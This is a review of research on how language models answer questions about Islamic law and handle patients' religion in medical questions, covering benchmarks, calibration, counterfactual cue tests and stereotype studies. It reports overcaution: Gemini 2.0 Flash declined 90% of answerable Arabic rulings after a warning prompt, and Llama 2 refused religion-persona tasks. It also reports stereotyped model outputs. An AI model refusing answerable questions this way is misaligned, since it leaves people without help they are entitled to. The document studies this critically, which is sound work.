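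The fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU are based on a single encyclopedia that sets out the rulings of the four Sunni schools. Many questions name a school and ask for its ruling, with other schools' rulings among the wrong options, so a model has to match the ruling to the right school. One asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The right answer is that it is a duty on the community, so enough people must do it but not everyone. The wrong options include the Maliki view that it is recommended and the Hanbali view that it binds each individual.

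A model's score on the Quran was a poor guide to its score on fiqh (Islamic law). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran and 72.7% on fiqh, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.2% and 84.9%. Abdelaal and colleagues list confusion between schools of law among the recurring mistakes. The same mistake appeared in some of their own questions, which they produced with the help of several GPT models. A professor at Al-Azhar University reviewed 213 questions and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school.

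Only about 5% of the fiqh questions, roughly 200, concern fasting, and none of the eight categories is medicine. A good score is some evidence that a model can distinguish between the schools, but much weaker evidence that it knows each school's rulings for a patient on insulin.

### Questions with four right answers

On 800 of the fiqh questions, all four options are correct because each gives the ruling of a different school and the question doesn't specify one. For example, one question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option says the marriage is valid, and the other three say in different words that it isn't. A model's answers across all 800 questions can still show whether it favors a school, since a model with no preference should pick each one about 200 times.

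A chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts depart from 200. For each school, one takes the difference between the actual and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. Here is an example with invented counts:

| School | Times chosen | Expected | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 280 | 200 | 6,400 ÷ 200 = 32 |
| Maliki | 200 | 200 | 0 ÷ 200 = 0 |
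| Shafi'i | 180 | 200 | 400 ÷ 200 = 2 |
| Hanbali | 140 | 200 | 3,600 ÷ 200 = 18 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 52 |

If a model had no preference among the four options, the total would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. The total here is 52, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these counts.

Testing 26 models makes at least one false positive likely, so Abdelaal and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold, which works out to a chi-squared of about 14.9. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools, with a chi-squared of 0.32. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, at 16.06, showed a significant preference. But they also report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. On 800 questions, that would be about 285 choices, giving a chi-squared of about 48 even if the model split the rest evenly. The Arabic-specialised models, which chose Hanafi 32% to 33% of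 the time, would also exceed the threshold. Unless those percentages come from far fewer answers, preferences for one school are more common than the paper concludes.

The design has other limits. In the marriage question, three options fit the view that the marriage is invalid, and a model's choice among them may depend on wording. The instructions also require a single-letter answer, so a model that would normally explain that the schools differ cannot do so. The test measures which view a model selects when it has to pick one, which it may not have to do in an ordinary conversation.

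An even spread may not be what a patient needs, either. If a Maliki woman doesn't mention her school, she will get the Maliki option from a balanced model only about a quarter of the time. She would be better off being asked which school she follows, or being told whose ruling she is getting.

### Free answers, and declining to answer

FiqhQA, a test from 2025, requires rulings in free text, which is closer to a patient's situation than choosing among four options. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues took 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of fiqh. They asked six models each question for all four schools, in English and in Arabic, for a total of 960 questions per model. GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, rated each answer fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

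GPT-4o was also the best of the models tested. In English, 46% of its answers were fully correct, 38% partly correct and 17% wrong. In Arabic, only 28% were fully correct, the same share as Fanar, but wrong answers rose slightly, to 19%, while partly correct answers rose to 53%. The partly correct group is hard to interpret because an answer could be placed there either for a legal mistake or for adding relevant information that the question hadn't asked for.

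GPT-4o's English answers were fully correct 56% of the time for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect the gap exists because more Hanafi material is available online. Their answer key may also have contributed, since they knew the Hanafi school best and used that knowledge to correct several entries. Terminology can also cause confusion, since *wajib* has a specific meaning in Hanafi law but means the same as *fard*, an obligation, in the other schools. A chatbot that tells a patient a fast is *wajib* without naming the school leaves her unsure how binding it is.

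The researchers also tested abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying "I don't know" when unsure. Abstention is respected in Islamic scholarship, where, according to a proverb, whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. The researchers gave three models a tenth of the questions and told them to abstain at the slightest doubt, threatening jail for a wrong answer. A stricter version added more warnings, including that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined.

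Under the basic warning, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 9% right and only 1% wrong. But without any warning, it had answered 26% of them fully correctly and another 51% partly correctly, so under the basic warning it would have turned away most people with an answerable question. In English it declined 20%, and roughly half of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o declined nothing in English under the basic warning and got about 45% wrong. Under the strict warning it declined 38% of the Arabic questions, yet 30% of its replies were wrong.

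Fanar's results are the oddest. It declined 25% of the English questions after the basic warning but only 4% after the strict one, so the stronger threat seems to have led it to answer more often. With 48 questions in each language, each answer accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences are harder to dismiss. They suggest that these models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right, and that how often they declined depended heavily on the prompt's language and wording.

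A system can also decide when to abstain without asking the model about its own doubts. The method in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, compares seven sets of model outputs on whether a quotation is genuine and abstains when they disagree too much. Atif and colleagues point out that for complicated questions, a competent system should ask for the missing facts rather than just abstain. For instance, if knowing whether a patient lives alone could settle her question under the 2009 fiqh resolution on diabetes, asking her would be better than replying "I don't know."

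### Why 46% and 93.8% are not comparable

Scores on tests of Islamic rulings depend heavily on the question format. GPT-4o was tested on both FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU. In Arabic, it gave fully correct free-text rulings 28% of the time on FiqhQA and chose the right option on 78.5% of IslamicMMLU's fiqh questions. The gap between GPT-4o's 46% on FiqhQA in 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash's 93.8% on IslamicMMLU in 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress over that year. Some of it may well be real improvement, since all six models in FiqhQA were older than the leaders in IslamicMMLU.

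With four options, a model can guess, rule out implausible answers or pick out a ruling it could not have written unprompted. It also can't lose marks for leaving out a condition. If FiqhQA's partly correct answers counted as passes, GPT-4o's score in Arabic would be 81%, close to its multiple-choice result. The two tests use different questions and source books, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with GPT-4o often getting the gist of a ruling right and missing the details. For a patient, details such as whether she must make up the days she misses may be the part that matters.

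Newer models scored higher on the same fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU. GPT-4o scored 78.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 85.9% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1%. No one appears to have published FiqhQA results for the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much their free-text rulings have improved.

### Whose view an answer should give

Each of these scores depends on someone's decision about what counts as a right answer, and people who care about religion disagree about that. Graham (2025), in *AI Christian Benchmark*, reports a test of the free versions of seven AI services on seven of the most-searched questions about Christianity, such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Seven Christian scholars graded the answers in 2025. DeepSeek R1 came first, just ahead of Perplexity, and Llama 3.7 came last. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly gave "all sides" answers, with roughly equal space for several religions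 and for non-religious views. None of the questions were about health.

The Gospel Coalition, the evangelical Protestant organisation behind the test, objects to such answers. It wants a chatbot to answer from the consensus of a tradition's adherents and then ask whether the user wants another perspective. It also says that every service could have scored 100 if the prompt had named a creed to follow, so the dispute is about how a model answers by default, not what it can produce.

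There is a good argument for answering a medical question about a faith from within that faith. A Catholic who asks whether her faith lets her donate a kidney probably wants to know what her church teaches. If the reply gives equal space to Islam, Judaism and secular ethics, she has to search for the answer, and she may come away thinking that her church's clear support is just one contested opinion among many. An answer based on Catholic teaching is shorter, more useful and more respectful of her faith.

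Adherents often have no consensus. *How does the general public view posthumous organ donation?*, a synthesis of interview studies, found religious beliefs ranging from outright rejection to unequivocal support. A Muslim man in Britain said that his organs would bear witness to his actions on Judgement Day, while a Muslim woman said that only the soul leaves when we die. In *Barriers and Facilitators Towards Deceased Organ Donation*, people from three religious groups in two Indian cities were mostly willing to donate but described a lack of religious direction, so the majority view among them would not show what their religions teach.

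The Gospel Coalition's recommendation of a consensus is awkward given its own warning that language models mistake "the common for the true". It could reply that consensus means the historic creeds, but someone still has to choose which creeds. In its own scoring, 65 or more broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, an early statement of belief that most churches share, while 80 or more reflects the organisation's founding documents and historic Protestant creeds. A Catholic answer that Catholics would consider excellent might therefore never reach 80.

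Islamic researchers have also tried scoring models by consensus. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes IslamTrust, a 2025 benchmark that measures how well models match consensus Sunni principles. The best model was only 66.5% aligned. This approach works for principles that Sunnis share, but not for questions on which experts disagree, such as whether an asthma inhaler breaks the fast.

Abdelaal and colleagues argue instead that marking a model down for following one school when the answer key follows another treats a legitimate difference of opinion as an error. Knowing the range of valid views can matter a great deal to a patient. If respected jurists differ on cases like that of the Dutch participant who fasted during breast cancer treatment, telling her so might free her to follow the more lenient view or ask a scholar she trusts.

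But someone must still decide which views are valid. IslamicMMLU includes four Sunni schools but leaves out Shia Islam, which the paper estimates makes up about 15% of Muslims. A longer list would be fairer but harder to use, because a person who feels ill can't follow even four different rulings at once.

The two positions can be largely reconciled for health questions. If a patient has named her tradition, a chatbot can give that tradition's view, say whose view it is, and mention a disagreement when it would change what she does. If she hasn't, it can ask. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), an August benchmark of Christian pastoral guidance, includes one setup that follows the user's stated preference and another that compares perspectives. Researchers could use the same design to test which kind of answer patients understand better and which leads to more mistakes.

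Chatbots may also leave religion out altogether. A consortium of four American universities tested 27 models on 150 everyday ethical questions, and the models mentioned religion less often than US adults expected, according to the summary in *FaithfulBench* (2026). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) dates the data to May 2026 and reports that the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. Most health questions are practical, and *JaleesBench* reports that the omission was greater on practical personal questions than on abstract ones about existence.

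### Other faiths

No published test of chatbots on Jewish, Catholic, Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh medical ethics appears to exist. The closest is AllFaith, a cross-faith benchmark from the same consortium. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) lists the members as Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The consortium's published work covers how models represent religion in matters such as grief, marriage and addiction, but doesn't check rulings on transplants or life support.

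Work on Buddhism has mostly tested translation. *PaliBench* (2026) compared ten models' translations of 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali with three scholars' versions, treating none of the three as definitive. The best models stayed within the normal variation between the scholars on more than 93% of passages, while the share of outliers ranged from 3% to 40% across the ten models. This method is practical when a tradition has several acceptable answers, and it could work for rulings as well as translations.

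A fluent translation can still misstate a teaching. *From Outliers to Errors*, a June 2026 audit, includes a Pali verse whose speaker says that when angry he neither speaks harshly nor advertises his own virtues. Claude and Grok instead had him refuse to praise "unworthy" or "unrighteous" things. GPT-5.5 and Gemini translated the line correctly, so the Pali was not too obscure for a model to translate.

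The closest Hindu example is *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (2024), which used more than 750 hours of a monk's public lectures to help models answer questions on Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy. *Live Gurbani Tracking* (2026) presents a system that captions sung Sikh scripture. Its developers decided that showing no caption is better than showing a wrong one, because Sikhs revere their scripture as a living Guru and consider a misspelling disrespectful. Neither project tests the answers a model would give to patients.

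Catholic medical ethics might be the easiest gap to fill, because the church has stated its position on subjects such as organ donation and a researcher could write an answer key from its documents. *Risky Treatments* explains that Jewish law (halakhah) favors deciding medical questions case by case, from the exact medical facts and the patient's circumstances. Questions for a Jewish test would therefore have to be detailed case histories, and some of the best replies would be requests for missing facts.

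## How mentioning a patient's religion changes the medical answer

People sometimes mention their religion in health questions where it isn't relevant. A man might write that he is Muslim and that his chest started to hurt at the mosque. Unless he was fasting, the likely causes are the same as for any other man of his age with the same symptoms and history. If the word "Muslim" leads a chatbot to a different diagnosis, that is a medical mistake, even if its information about Islamic law is accurate.

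Researchers look for this mistake with a counterfactual test. They add a cultural cue that should not change the correct answer to a medical question, then compare the same model's answers to the original and edited versions. The questions usually come from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, each with a short case history. Ideally, a clinician reads the edited version and confirms that the correct answer is still correct. Unlike word-association tests, which can show what a model links with a religion in general, a counterfactual test shows whether a cue affects a medical decision.

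### One case in eleven versions

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) applied this test to 150 MedQA questions. A language model wrote cues for three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. For each group, one version of the question had a label ("a 31-year-old Muslim man"), one had a contextual detail (symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque) and one had both. A clinician reviewed every version. As a control, another version added a neutral sentence about the patient arriving with a family member and showing ID at registration. Including the original, each question had 11 versions, for a total of 1,650.

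In one of the study's examples, a 39-year-old man develops chest pain and nausea at a bar. In the Muslim context version, the pain begins after a heavy meal at a religious gathering, which a doctor might take as a hint of indigestion. An edit like this can make a wrong answer more tempting without changing the right one, so some of the measured effect may come from the meal and not the religion. The label sometimes gave a region as well as a faith, so the study can't separate the effect of "Muslim" from that of "Middle Eastern".

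The table shows how many of 150 questions each model answered correctly when it had to reply with only the letter of its choice. The cues are those for Middle Eastern Muslims.

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Label | Context | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 139 | 136 | 135 | 136 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139 | 141 | 142 | 141 | 130 |
| MedGemma 27B | 108 | 109 | 105 | 105 | 104 |
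| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| MedGemma 4B | 81 | 79 | 78 | 81 | 76 |

The simplest measure is accuracy, which for GPT-5.2 fell 7.3 percentage points with both cues, from 92.7% (139 correct answers) to 85.3% (128). At least 11 of the 139 originally correct answers (7.9%) must have become wrong. The number could be higher, because each wrong answer that became right would offset a correct one that became wrong.

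Every model did worse with both cues than with the original question. A single cue had much less effect on the two strongest models. GPT-5.2 lost four correct answers with the Muslim label and three with the context, but it also lost three with the neutral sentence. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with either cue alone. Llama 3.1 lost six correct answers with the neutral sentence, more than with the Muslim label, so any added text may lower its accuracy.

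Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to labels than to context. That fits Llama 3.1, which lost an average of 4.7 points across the three groups with a label alone and 6.7 with both a label and context, but not DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.1 points with a label alone and lost 5.8 with both.

### When the models had to explain

In a second round, the models wrote two or three sentences of medical reasoning before choosing an answer. Some replies were incomplete, so the comparison covers 147 questions. For this round, the paper also reports two measures of changes in individual answers, which a change in accuracy can hide. The flip rate is the share of all questions on which the model's choice changed, whether or not either choice was right. The harmful flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

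GPT-5.2 answered 134 of the 147 original questions correctly and 128 of the versions with both Muslim cues, a drop of 4.1 percentage points. It changed its answer on 11 questions, a flip rate of 7.5%. Eight of the 134 correct answers became wrong, a harmful flip rate of 6.0%. Of the other three changes, two must have been from wrong to right and one from one wrong answer to another.

Explaining seems to have helped when there was only one cue. With the Muslim label alone, GPT-5.2 answered 136 questions correctly, two more than with the original wording. With both cues, all five models still lost accuracy on average across the three groups, though MedGemma 27B lost no accuracy on the Muslim versions.

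The explanations also suggested what had gone wrong. An automated judge flagged those that referred to the patient's identity or region. When GPT-5.2 was given both cues, 24 of its 43 flagged explanations ended in a wrong answer, compared with about 12% of all its answers in those versions. In the flagged cases they read, the researchers found that stereotypes had displaced the clinical findings. Models assumed without evidence that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or blamed a diet or lifestyle that wasn't in the question. The 24 of 43 figure is weaker evidence, because a model might bring up culture mainly on questions that are already hard for it.

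The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-R1 can't be right as published. The paper reports 210 wrong answers among the model's flagged explanations for versions with both cues, but the model's accuracy scores imply only about 56 wrong answers in total for those versions.

### How strong the evidence is

The paper reports that accuracy differed between versions for every model, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ from Cochran's Q, which tests whether success rates on the same questions differ across several conditions. The published scores don't support a p-value that small for GPT-5.2, which got between 128 and 139 questions right on each of the ten versions (the original and nine cultural ones). Q is largest when the model's errors overlap as much as those totals allow, and even then it would be about 55, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. A significant result would also show only that at least one version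 differed from the others, not which one or by how much.

The confidence intervals are more informative. For each model and group, the researchers compared accuracy with both cues against accuracy on the original version in the round with explanations. Only 3 of the 15 intervals exclude zero: DeepSeek-R1 on the Muslim and Southeast Asian versions, and MedGemma 4B on the Southeast Asian version. The paper's text identifies the Indigenous version as the one where DeepSeek-R1 reliably declined, but that interval includes zero. GPT-5.2's interval for the Muslim versions runs from a loss of 8.2 points to no change. Ten of its answers changed between right and wrong, eight in one direction and two in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

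Thirteen of the 15 estimates are negative, which suggests that the combined cues do some harm. But 150 questions are too few to show how much the cues harm a particular model's answers, and GPT-5.2's loss of 11 answers is not a general error rate for Muslim patients.

### Chance and distraction

Models can also change their answers even when the question stays the same, because they usually pick each next word partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Instability Floors*. In August and September 2026, they ran 16 invented cases through clinical agents, up to ten times each, with identical wording. The agents made decisions such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different decisions in 8.7% of paired runs. The rate was 21.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

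In Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri's study, Llama 3.1 8B changed 21.8% of its answers when a Muslim label was added to the question. The tasks are different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they show why a flip rate should be compared with a baseline from repeated runs. That baseline also depends on the settings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues turned the randomness off, Llama's answers no longer varied between runs. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri report neither their settings nor any repeat runs of the original questions.

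Four of the five models reportedly changed no answers after the neutral sentence. If that is correct, random variation can't explain the changes after culture was mentioned. But zero changes is surprising for Llama 3.1, which changed at least six answers after the same sentence when it replied with only a letter. Anyone repeating the study should check that the neutral answers came from separate runs.

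A flip rate close to the baseline doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. Suppose a model recommends admission 90% of the time for a patient with no stated religion and 80% of the time for the same patient described as Muslim. Two runs without the religion will disagree 18% of the time and two runs with it 32%, which gives an average baseline of 25%. One run of each will disagree 26% of the time, so a ten-point difference in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the changes, as with the eight harmful and two helpful flips above.

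The neutral control also has a weakness, because a model can easily ignore a bland sentence about showing ID, whereas a mosque or a wedding is vivid. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) found that irrelevant remarks with no cultural content, such as a medical word used in a non-medical sense, could reduce accuracy on similar exam questions by up to 17.9%. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of remark on nine open models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.2 points, about as much as it lost on average with both cultural cues. When the team chose each remark for its power to mislead, the nine models lost 19 to 32 points. One such remark, that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, led Llama to choose teardrop cells as the finding.

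Those remarks contained medical hints, unlike most religious cues, but some of the effect that looks like cultural bias may still be ordinary distraction. A better control for evening prayer at a mosque would be an equally vivid secular scene, such as an evening film at a cinema. If mentioning the mosque worsened the answers more than mentioning the cinema, religion would be the likelier cause.

Exam questions may also exaggerate the problem because their writers choose details for a purpose. ABR's *Guidelines for sex and gender term usage* (2025) quotes an item-writing guide that allows patient characteristics that are clinically relevant or make the wrong options more convincing. A model trained on such questions could reasonably treat an added mention of religion as a clue, but it might not do so in a patient's rambling message about a sore knee.

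Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar instability when questions mentioned a patient's race and sex. They added six descriptions, such as "a 45-year-old Black male", to 150 MedQA questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But the study included no religious cues or clinician review, and some additions made little sense, such as a 45-year-old introduced before a case about a newborn.

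### A test sixteen times larger

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models on 2,364 MedQA questions about adults, leaving out questions that already mentioned religion or sexual orientation. They inserted a short statement, such as "The patient is Muslim" or "The patient identifies as heterosexual", just before the final sentence of each case. They used about 16 times as many questions as the earlier study, so chance affects the results about a quarter as much. The table shows the original accuracy and the change in percentage points after each statement.

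| Model | Original | Heterosexual | Catholic | Muslim | Atheist | Homosexual | Homosexual and Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −0.84 | −0.63 | −0.67 | −1.35 | −1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −0.77 | −1.48 | −1.10 | −2.92 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −1.53 | −1.15 | −0.55 | −3.05 | −3.56 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −1.86 | −2.06 | −2.19 | −7.21 | −2.65 |
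| Qwen3 30B | 73.39% | −0.25 | −0.97 | −1.60 | −0.21 | −0.97 | −2.28 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 8B | 64.21% | −1.60 | −1.10 | −2.41 | −0.72 | −2.37 | −4.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.57% | −1.65 | −1.52 | −1.31 | −0.12 | −2.62 | −2.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.77% | −1.52 | +0.51 | −1.06 | −0.51 | −3.39 | −1.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.58% | +0.72 | +1.15 | +0.09 | +0.60 | −0.33 | −1.31 |

Mentioning religion alone had small effects, and only a few were statistically significant. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points when the patient was described as Muslim, a net loss of about 15 correct answers out of 2,364 questions. It fell slightly more, by 0.80 points, when the patient was described as heterosexual, which few people would expect to provoke bias. In six of the nine models, "heterosexual" lowered accuracy more than "Muslim" did. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the extra sentence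 rather than from anything the models associate with Islam.

"Homosexual" caused larger losses in most models, and some combinations with a religion or atheism caused even larger ones. Bio-Medical-Llama lost 2.37 points with "homosexual", 1.10 with "Catholic" and 5.58 with both, more than the two separate losses added together. Only eight of the 27 combinations exceeded the sum of the separate losses in this way. OpenBioLLM lost far less when the patient was homosexual and Muslim than when the patient was only homosexual, which is hard to explain as accumulating prejudice.

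The wording mattered about as much as the identity. When Testoni and Calixto moved the description into the opening line of the case, OpenBioLLM's loss for "homosexual" fell from 7.21 points to 3.50, while its loss for "homosexual and Muslim" rose from 2.65 to 5.23.

Neither study gives much reason to think that the word "Muslim" alone greatly changes a leading model's exam answers. GPT-5.2 lost four answers out of 150 with the Muslim label and three with the neutral sentence. The larger losses came from combining a label with a scene, which only the smaller study tested. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that test with a few thousand questions and the models of late 2026, which would be the most useful next step.

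Patients rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from. Testoni and Calixto removed the options for three models and had an automated judge mark the free-text answers. GPT-5.1 then lost 3.81 points when the patient was described as homosexual, compared with 1.35 points in the multiple-choice test. In one case the findings pointed to kidney failure caused by liver disease, but GPT-5.1 answered HIV-related kidney disease when the patient was described as homosexual. They tested only sexual orientation in this way, so the effect of religion on free-text answers is unknown, though the multiple-choice results may understate it.

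### Whether the model knows it is unsure

A wrong answer does less harm if the system detects that the answer may be wrong and refers the patient to a doctor. This requires good calibration. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence with semantic entropy, which is based on how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options each time. An option chosen in a fraction p of the ten answers contributes −p log p to the entropy. They divided the total entropy by log 4, the maximum with four options, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a confidence score. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. If eight answers choose one option and two choose another, the entropy is 0.50, which becomes 0.36 after dividing by log 4, so the confidence is 0.64. When answers are free text, a second model first has to group those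 that mean the same thing.

The Brier score then measures how closely a model's confidence matches whether its answers are right. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and the score for each question is the squared difference between that number and the model's confidence. A confidence of 0.64 scores 0.13 for a right answer and 0.41 for a wrong one. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores 1 on that question, the worst possible. The model's Brier score is the average over all questions, so lower is better.

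GPT-5.1's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.07 on the original questions. Adding "Muslim" to them improved the score by 1.5% and adding "Catholic" improved it by 6.3%, while "homosexual" made it 6.0% worse. Llama 3.1 70B's score got 10.9% worse with "Muslim", but that was a rise of less than 0.01 from an original score of 0.08. It got 13.6% worse with "heterosexual" and 29.3% worse with "homosexual". The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also rises when a model gets more answers wrong.

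Most models became slightly less confident after an added statement, which is appropriate if they also make more mistakes. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini, whose confidence barely fell. When the statement included the word "homosexual", its accuracy fell by 3.05 points and its confidence by only 0.13, so a system that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would probably have missed many of the new errors. With "Muslim", accuracy fell by 1.15 points and confidence by 0.09.

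### When religion is clinically relevant

Both studies assume that religion should not change the answer, but sometimes it should. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri ask in their introduction whether a cue such as Ramadan fasting could lead a model away from the correct diagnosis. But if a patient taking gliclazide becomes confused at five in the afternoon, knowing about the fast would help a good doctor correctly diagnose low blood sugar. The same cue would be irrelevant to a broken wrist, so the clinician has to check each question separately.

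Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that a group can have a statistical association with a disease even when the case doesn't depend on it. A model might then be right to lower its confidence in its first answer a little. It would still be wrong to let a weak association outweigh specific findings, as GPT-5.1 did in the kidney case.

Religion usually affects health through what a person does, such as fasting, avoiding gelatin or refusing a transfusion. ECFMG's *USMLE Review Focuses on Patient Individuality* describes a similar principle in the US licensing exam. The exam treats race, ethnicity and culture as social categories with no link to biology, though known ancestry may matter. Any such characteristics in a case should be based on what the patient reports, not what the doctor assumes. By the same principle, a chatbot has good reason to change its advice when a user says they are fasting,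 but if the user says only that they are Muslim, it has at most a reason to ask about their practices.

A test that only rewards unchanged answers can't measure whether a model follows this principle. A model that ignored religion would have a flip rate of zero and still fail the woman who asks how to take her tablets during Ramadan. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found this flaw in 32 of them. One of the paper's own questions describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item the shop may refuse to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab. Treating the two alike is wrong because US law requires reasonable accommodation of religious practice.

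Their solution is to include both kinds of question and report two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring different treatment that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model treated groups differently when it shouldn't have. On a test with 100 health questions in which a fast matters and 100 in which it doesn't, a chatbot that adjusted its advice correctly for the first 100 and needlessly for the rest would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A chatbot that never adjusted its advice would score 0 for difference awareness, and its contextual awareness would be undefined because the formula would divide 0 by 0.

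### Why deleting religion is a poor remedy

Removing religion from every question before the model sees it could prevent the mistakes that irrelevant mentions can cause, but it would also remove details that affect treatment. If the software deleted "Ramadan" from the question about tablets, the woman would get the ordinary instructions and might take a full dose before a day without food. A Jehovah's Witness could get a surgical plan that relied on blood she refuses. A developer could have the software delete religion only where it is irrelevant, as it probably is in a question about a sprained ankle, but the software would then have to judge when religion matters, which is the judgement the model gets wrong.

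It is also hard to delete every sign of a patient's religion. Testoni and Calixto point out that models can infer personal characteristics from indirect signs such as family history or writing style. Removing "Muslim" would still leave mentions of the mosque and the evening prayer, and perhaps the patient's name. They also argue that a model isn't safe if it is reliable only on perfectly cleaned text, because real medical notes are never perfectly clean.

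Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details is simple, but it doesn't seem to work. When Hong and colleagues tried it on questions containing misleading remarks, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 40.7% to 40.5%. In another run, Llama called a remark about an aunt's parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue anyway. The researchers had more success with a method that works inside the model, finding the sentence that most influences the answer and blocking it if it doesn't fit the rest of the case. This raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points in three models but lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions with no misleading remark. They didn't test the method on religion, where it could block a relevant sentence about fasting, which may look as out of place in a list of symptoms as one about a parrot.

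Another option is to have the model decide whether the detail matters before it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* Each model first judged whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answered in light of that judgement. Compared with four other ways of prompting, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The questions were about subjects such as hiring and offensive remarks, not medicine. Correcting a mistaken first judgement also didn't always improve the final answer, so a chatbot could recognise that a patient's fast matters and still recommend the wrong dose.

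## Stereotyped associations and the handling of religious requests

A chatbot can give the right diagnosis and still describe a patient unfairly. Suppose a nurse asks one to write handover notes on a patient who has requested halal meals. If the notes call him "resistant" and nothing he did supports the word, the chatbot has stereotyped him, and the next nurse may treat him differently. Exam questions can't detect this, so researchers look for it by having a model finish a sentence, write a story or choose between two groups.

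### From violent completions to refusals

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations were violent. The rate for Christians was 13% to 15%. GPT-3 also completed an analogy about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

The count of violent continuations was rough because any text containing a listed word, even as part of another word, counted as violent. The list included "shot" and "ax", so a story about two men ordering shots of vodka would have counted. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) repeated the test on a retrained GPT-3 and found violence in about 3% of continuations about Muslims and in none about Christians or Hindus.

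That improvement was fragile. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found several times as much violence in the models' output when they used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim". The bias was many times stronger in the version of ChatGPT available at the time, however they worded the prompt.

Some models instead refused to answer. In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues told seven models to answer as a person of a given religion and name the emotion that person would feel in everyday situations. Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the time when the person was Jewish and 32% when the person was Muslim, compared with 6% for Catholics. The newer Llama 3 70B refused less than 0.1% of the time when the person was Jewish or Muslim, and GPT-4o never refused. When the models did answer, their answers were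 often stereotyped. All seven tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, and Llama 3 8B often attributed "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, to Jews.

### How a model can reject a stereotype and still use it

Recent models do very well on direct tests of bias. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions whose right answer is often that there isn't enough information to say. But *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) found harmful stereotypes in stories written by all 23 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

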